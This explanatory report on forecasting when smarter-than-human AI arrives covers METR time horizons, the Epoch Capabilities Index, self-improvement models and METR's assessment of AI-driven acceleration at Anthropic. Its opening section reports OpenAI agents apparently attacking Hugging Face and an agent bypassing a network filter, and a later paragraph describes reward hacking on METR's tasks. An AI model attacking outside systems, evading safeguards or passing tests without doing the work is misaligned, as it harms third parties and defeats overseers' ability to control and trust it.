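### Deliberate restraint

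Companies and governments can also decide to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). Both steps followed the discovery that its agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards.

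The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. The American government has not required companies to manage it. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six technology companies in late September is voluntary.

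Compute has so far kept growing despite these pauses. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists tests, published on 17 November, of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. The tests don't show how much of the paused training has resumed.

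A short pause delays the forecast date by no more than the length of the pause, because companies keep installing chips in the meantime and can train on a larger system afterwards. A lasting restriction has a much bigger effect. If it halved the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the wait for a thousandfold increase would lengthen from 4.3 years to 7.5, and a fixed cap on the size of training runs could prevent the increase altogether. Restraint also probably depends on how capable AI has become. OpenAI paused because of what its most capable models had done, so the pressure to slow down may grow as AI approaches smarter-than-human ability.

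## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can finish

Forecasters can't tell which jobs a model could do from its loss or training compute, but METR's time horizon bears more directly on that question. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People soon extended the curve to tasks that take a person a month or a year. Many took it as a forecast that AI able to replace most office workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputed that reading at the time.

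### How METR measures a time horizon

METR still follows the method of Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, though with more tasks:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The January 2026 set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take more than a working day.
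2. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed.
3. Give each task to an AI model six times, with suitable tools, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.
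6. Do this for models released over several years, plot the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks. The programmer has to process payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

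The curve in step 4 has two adjustable numbers:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)**

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. Taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours makes k equal to 1, and the curve then predicts these success rates:

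| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9% |

A model with a 16-hour horizon would therefore still fail about one in 17 tasks that take a person an hour. If a job needs 98% reliability, the model could be trusted only with tasks of up to about 20 minutes. That figure is doubtful, because METR has too few tasks to check the ends of the curve. In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length.

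The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon may also have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

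Marcus considers human time a flawed measure of how hard a task is for a machine. It works fairly well within METR's tasks, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. But it may not work everywhere. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between the models' success and a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours the job takes. The METR researcher who wrote the note on limits still doesn't know why.

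### One dataset, three doubling times

In January 2026, METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting others. This raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives the revised horizons of some leading models, along with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR.

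| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

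The revision made progress look faster. GPT-4's horizon fell by between 35% and 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the slope of the trend depends partly on which tasks are in the set.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a forecast date by only one or two months.

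The choice of starting year has a larger effect. Suppose the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, and the threshold is a working month of 167 hours. Reaching the threshold would then take log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings.

| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait | Date of a one-month horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
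| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 15 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 months | January 2028 |

All three rates come from the same series, fitted over different periods. So far the recent rates have forecast better. In the nine months after METR published the original paper, horizons grew about sixfold, but a doubling every 196 days would have given only 2.6-fold growth. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the long trend to a one-month horizon in 2030. The same slope now gives a date about two years earlier, because models' horizons are already longer than that trend predicted.

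Cotra's forecast also soon looked too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

The faster rate may not last, though. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argued that the recent gains came from early increases in reinforcement learning that took little compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. A forecaster who accepts this might use a doubling time of 89 days for the next few doublings and one closer to 196 days after that.

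### Running out of tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and by early 2026 it was short of such tasks. Its set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. This shortage is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. The lower end, 5.3 hours, is the same as METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no progress between the two models to a twelvefold gain.

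METR's staff warned people not to take the latest estimates too literally, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The extrapolation to a working month therefore starts from a lower bound. If the true horizon was already 32 hours, it would reach a working month one doubling sooner, which is three months at the fastest rate and more than six at the slowest.

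Cheating makes the long tasks harder to score. Models sometimes pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Any rule they adopt can bias the result. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the run out shifts the sample towards tasks that are hard to cheat on. Because there are so few long tasks, a few of these decisions could move a leading model's horizon by hours.

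METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research and warned that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

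Adding long tasks lets the test measure AI on longer work, but makes the human times less certain. Timing three people on a 167-hour task would take about 500 hours of skilled work, or $75,000 at $150 an hour, and some of the people would probably fail. METR had already estimated the human times for most of its long tasks. In the January set, it had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

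This uncertainty matters less to a forecast than one might expect, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong blogger ErnestScribbler (2026). METR treats each human time as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failures and the guesses, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

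A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so this error would move the date of a one-month horizon by three and a half months at the fastest rate and almost eight at the slowest. But an error that affects only the long tasks would also change the slope. If METR's strongest programmers tended to attempt the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and growth has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. If METR's guesses for the long tasks are too high, growth has been slower than the chart shows, and some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 did not happen.

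### What length of task would be enough?

METR's method produces a curve, but the forecaster has to choose what task length would count as smarter than human. A working month is a convenient round figure, and nobody has shown that an AI with a one-month horizon would outperform the best humans at anything beyond tasks like METR's.

Raising the threshold delays the date by relatively little. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours, and a 40-year career of 80,000 hours is just over 12. At 89 days per doubling, a model would reach the career-length horizon three years after March 2026. At 196 days, it would take six and a half years. Not knowing whether the right threshold is a month or a career therefore makes the date uncertain by about two years at the fast rate and almost five at the slow one.

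These calculations assume that the threshold is finite, but it may not be. The METR researcher thinks there is a good argument that a general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. People get through long projects by dividing them up, checking their work and learning what they need on the way. An AI that did all of this as well as people do would not start to fail at any particular project length. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so on this view the doublings have to come faster before such an AI arrives. Some forecasters build this speed-up into their models, but there is little data on how sharp it would be. The METR researcher notes that changing this one setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the date of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

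The infinite horizon depends on an idealised picture of people, who also fail more often at longer projects. If METR measured an individual programmer the way it measures a model, the programmer might well have a finite 50% horizon. This suggests comparing the success rates of models and people on the same tasks instead. The threshold would then be the point at which the model succeeds at least as often as the best people on tasks of every length, which it could do with a finite horizon.

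That proposal needs human failure rates, which METR's averages leave out. The METR researcher explains that many people failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their failures are a poor guide to human ability. But when ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, because the tasks turned out to be harder for people than they had seemed from successful attempts alone.

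METR has also compared people and models by cost. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, and only the two newest, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made gains that held up. The highest horizon would pay for 22 hours of human labour, which is the same order of magnitude as METR's time horizons for 2026. But the human costs come from two interviews and one AI model's estimates, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

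Smarter-than-human AI also has to be good at nearly all intellectual work, while METR's main chart covers software and closely related fields. Using the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons on those tasks double as fast as in software, they are 16 to 19 months behind with a doubling time of 89 days, and 34 to 43 months behind with a doubling time of 196 days. A forecaster who takes a date from the software trend has to add this delay, and more for any field that is further behind.

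Even within software, it is unclear what a very long horizon means. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but people usually work with others on projects that last months. The METR researcher asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job unsupervised. METR can't tell from its data, because none of its tasks involve back-and-forth with a person. Models have also done some very well-specified jobs far beyond their measured horizons. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

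### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses all the scores together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

The best score in Epoch's tables rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, or about 9 points a year. It then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, a little above Epoch's fitted rate of 14 since late 2024. OpenAI also calculates the index internally, and its version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In an investigation covered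 by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's version has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

Forecasters use the ECI to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's 131-day figure. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the five-point ratio comes from the same models. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds above the range that METR can measure.

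The index has no level that marks human ability, let alone the best human ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to establish that AI is accelerating, a forecaster needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. According to Lewis, benchmark data can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from no successes to a few matters far more than going from a few to many.

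Lewis is right that a steady 14 points a year need not mean steady progress in anything people care about. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing as the threshold a score that reliably accompanies some real ability, because the points below it then don't have to represent equal amounts of progress. But nobody knows what that score would be for smarter-than-human AI.

### Do the horizons carry over to real work?

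Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR takes its human completion times from a small, unrepresentative group, and that the tasks don't much resemble real jobs. A computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource carefully.

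METR acknowledged these differences in its original paper and found that models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, models' success dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Benchmarks like this one may also overstate AI's abilities. Developers can use almost any task a computer can score as training material for reinforcement learning, so they train models heavily on the kind of work METR can measure.

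The best evidence on real work comes from the AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published its first detailed figures on what its coding agents accomplish for its researchers, and it updated them in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

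Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

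We can turn OpenAI's figures into rough time horizons with METR's formula. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks, and drawing the curve through both success rates, gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
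| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's two slower rates. The 80% horizon hardly grew because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are much less certain because they describe tasks far shorter than those used in the calculation.

Naam bases his criticism on the 80% horizon. Using OpenAI's fuller data, and raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he also gets about 16 minutes. For similar data from Google DeepMind, he gets about nine minutes. He then uses the ECI to estimate what METR's benchmark would show for such models. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times the real horizon, and roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times the real horizon.

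Both benchmark figures are extrapolations that extend the five-point rule past the models METR has tested. If we instead use the four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the gap with OpenAI's data is 15-fold. This comparison understates the gap, because the model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using in October, but it shows how much of the gap comes from extrapolation.

Another part of the gap comes from how METR times people. The programmers it hires are new to each task, while OpenAI estimates how long its own work would take. Naam accepts that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's times suggest. If it is ten times, the messiness of real work has to explain only about a threefold gap, which 1.7 doublings would close. That would take five months at 89 days per doubling, or 11 months at 196 days.

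If real horizons grow as fast as those on the benchmark, even the full 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or between 15 and 33 months. Naam recognizes this but argues that real horizons grow more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend from June to October. This is his more serious argument, because slower growth lengthens every doubling instead of adding a single delay, as a fixed gap does.

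The evidence for slower growth is still limited. It covers a few months at one company, and at 50% success the same company's figures show growth close to METR's slower rates. The tasks also changed over the period. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate will rise even if the models don't improve. But if they give better models harder work, the success rate will understate the progress. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks, though those tasks are less realistic.

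OpenAI's researchers also find the agents more useful than an 80% horizon of 16 minutes suggests. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's staff. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. They were judging their own company's product, but they also used it heavily, at a median of $2,400 a day at list prices. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if people can quickly spot the failures and try again.

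This kind of usefulness doesn't grow in proportion to the time horizon. The METR researcher points out that if a model needs half as many interventions, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. To estimate how much an agent speeds up research, he would want to know how much time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves.

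## AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this process, now called recursive self-improvement, to lead to an "intelligence explosion".

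Good's intelligence explosion starts only after smarter-than-human AI exists, so it can't affect when that AI arrives. But AI that does only part of a researcher's job can help produce the next model sooner, which brings the arrival date forward. The doubling formula takes the doubling time as given. If better AI shortens the doubling time, an estimate based on past data will be too long for future models.

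### When the loop sustains itself

Better AI doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up. It adds research labour, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. The result depends on which effect is stronger. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour, with a fixed stock of chips:

**yearly growth rate of A = constant × L^λ / A^β**

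The exponent λ is 1 if doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research, and its labour grows in proportion to A^σ. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, σ is 1. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(σλ − β), so progress keeps accelerating on its own only if:

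**σ × λ > β**

Take σ as 1 and λ as 0.5, which is the value if labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take this long:

| β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 15% longer | 20.2 years |

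A difference of 0.2 in one hard-to-measure exponent separates an explosion from a slowdown. The result also depends on the assumption that the stock of chips is fixed. A company that keeps buying chips can accelerate its progress for as long as it can pay for them, even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project allowed for this feedback in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, its scenario of April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic dated it in two ways. The simpler method extended METR's time horizons:

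1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon at which a superhuman coder exists. Lifland chose ten years of human work and Jurkovic a month and a half.
3. Give roughly equal weight to a steady doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling.
4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for the help that AI gives researchers along the way.

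They repeated the calculation many times, varying most of the settings, and got a range of dates. The other method, which they favoured, started from the date when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and added time for AI to gain the abilities that real work requires but the test doesn't measure.

Because the doubling time in step 3 keeps shrinking, the curve passes every finite level by a fixed date, as in the earlier example of an accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, this total approaches 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, which is when the curve becomes infinite.

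| Threshold, as a multiple of the present level | Steady 4-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 1 million | 80 months | 35 months |
| 1 billion | 120 months | 38 months |

Raising the threshold a millionfold, from the first row to the last, adds nearly seven years to the steady forecast but only one year to the accelerating one. If the accelerating curve is right, the length of task that counts as smarter than human matters little to the forecast, but the date depends heavily on how fast the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the curve becomes infinite at 80 months. If each takes 15% less, it does so at 27 months.

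### titotal's critique and the reply

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the model's code in June 2025 and objected most strongly to this feature. With the published settings, the accelerating curve becomes infinite 45 months after its start, around the beginning of 2029, whatever the threshold. When another reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common date in the simulations was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

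titotal pointed out that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, and had given little reason to prefer this curve to the many others that grow faster than an exponential. They had suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job usually needs someone experienced, and AI models learn from whatever examples exist. The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it didn't reproduce METR's earlier horizons or a believable history of how much AI had helped researchers.

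Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of this and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug. Correcting how the code phased in AI's help with research moved the median date about nine months later. All the changes prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

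They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. One reason they gave was that a general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. They also argued that a one-minute task mostly tests specific knowledge, while very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns those skills should improve on all the longest tasks at once.

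These are good reasons to expect the doublings to get shorter eventually, but they don't show when that will start or how fast it will happen, and the forecast date depends on both. In response to the broader criticism that nobody should base decisions on such a model, the group replied that people have to act on some estimate, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. That seems right, provided readers know that fixing bugs alone can shift the forecast date by most of a year.

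The group's later AI Futures Model simulates the feedback in more detail. As AI improves, it takes over more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. Both changes speed up the next round of improvements. Each forecaster enters a range for every setting, and the program samples from these ranges to simulate thousands of possible futures. The model also estimates how much AI is already speeding up progress, which people can check before any superhuman researcher exists. In August 2026, the probability that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's.

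### METR inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an estimate of that size in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage.

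METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Given all the evidence, most of the METR staff involved thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

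METR worked out the cause partly by elimination. Training compute had not started growing faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is now an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of that 0.9 gain is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation for the two ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, without accounting for uncertainty about the 80%.

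Some evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is public, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

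### Why doubling progress takes so much labour

Cotra (2026), who took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require far more than doubling what researchers get done. Her reason is that a model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

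Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the example above, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the increase in labour needed at present is tenfold, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside.

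The last step has a large effect. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that software normally improves threefold a year, with growth in staff and chips just offsetting the rising difficulty. If AI then multiplies research labour by nine, software at first improves three times as fast. If AI's help stays at ninefold, the speed-up falls to twofold after about six months and keeps falling. Progress can stay at double the old rate only if AI keeps getting more useful to researchers, which makes METR's finding more striking if it is correct.

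Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits the staff's figure of 12, but both numbers are so rough that their agreement is weak evidence. Before the assessment, informed outsiders had expected far less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times faster. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Either these outsiders were badly wrong or METR is, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would settle it.

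### What Anthropic removed

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR could still give its overall conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted material. METR admitted that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

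Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

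Anthropic has a stake in the exact figure because it has committed to stronger security and internal monitoring by the time its progress reaches a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it applies only if AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

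In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR had judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

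The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate can't establish whether the threshold of two has been met. For a forecaster, the disputed cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact size. If AI is responsible, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve. If the cause was a single breakthrough or a change in training methods, its effect will probably fade.

### The revision of 10 November

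Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast. A 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI put the real world about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of them now thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that smarter-than-human AI would arrive before 2028.

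They reached these dates in several ways. They updated the AI Futures Model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those futures had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The median date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which implies slower growth than was typical of the remaining futures.

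| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

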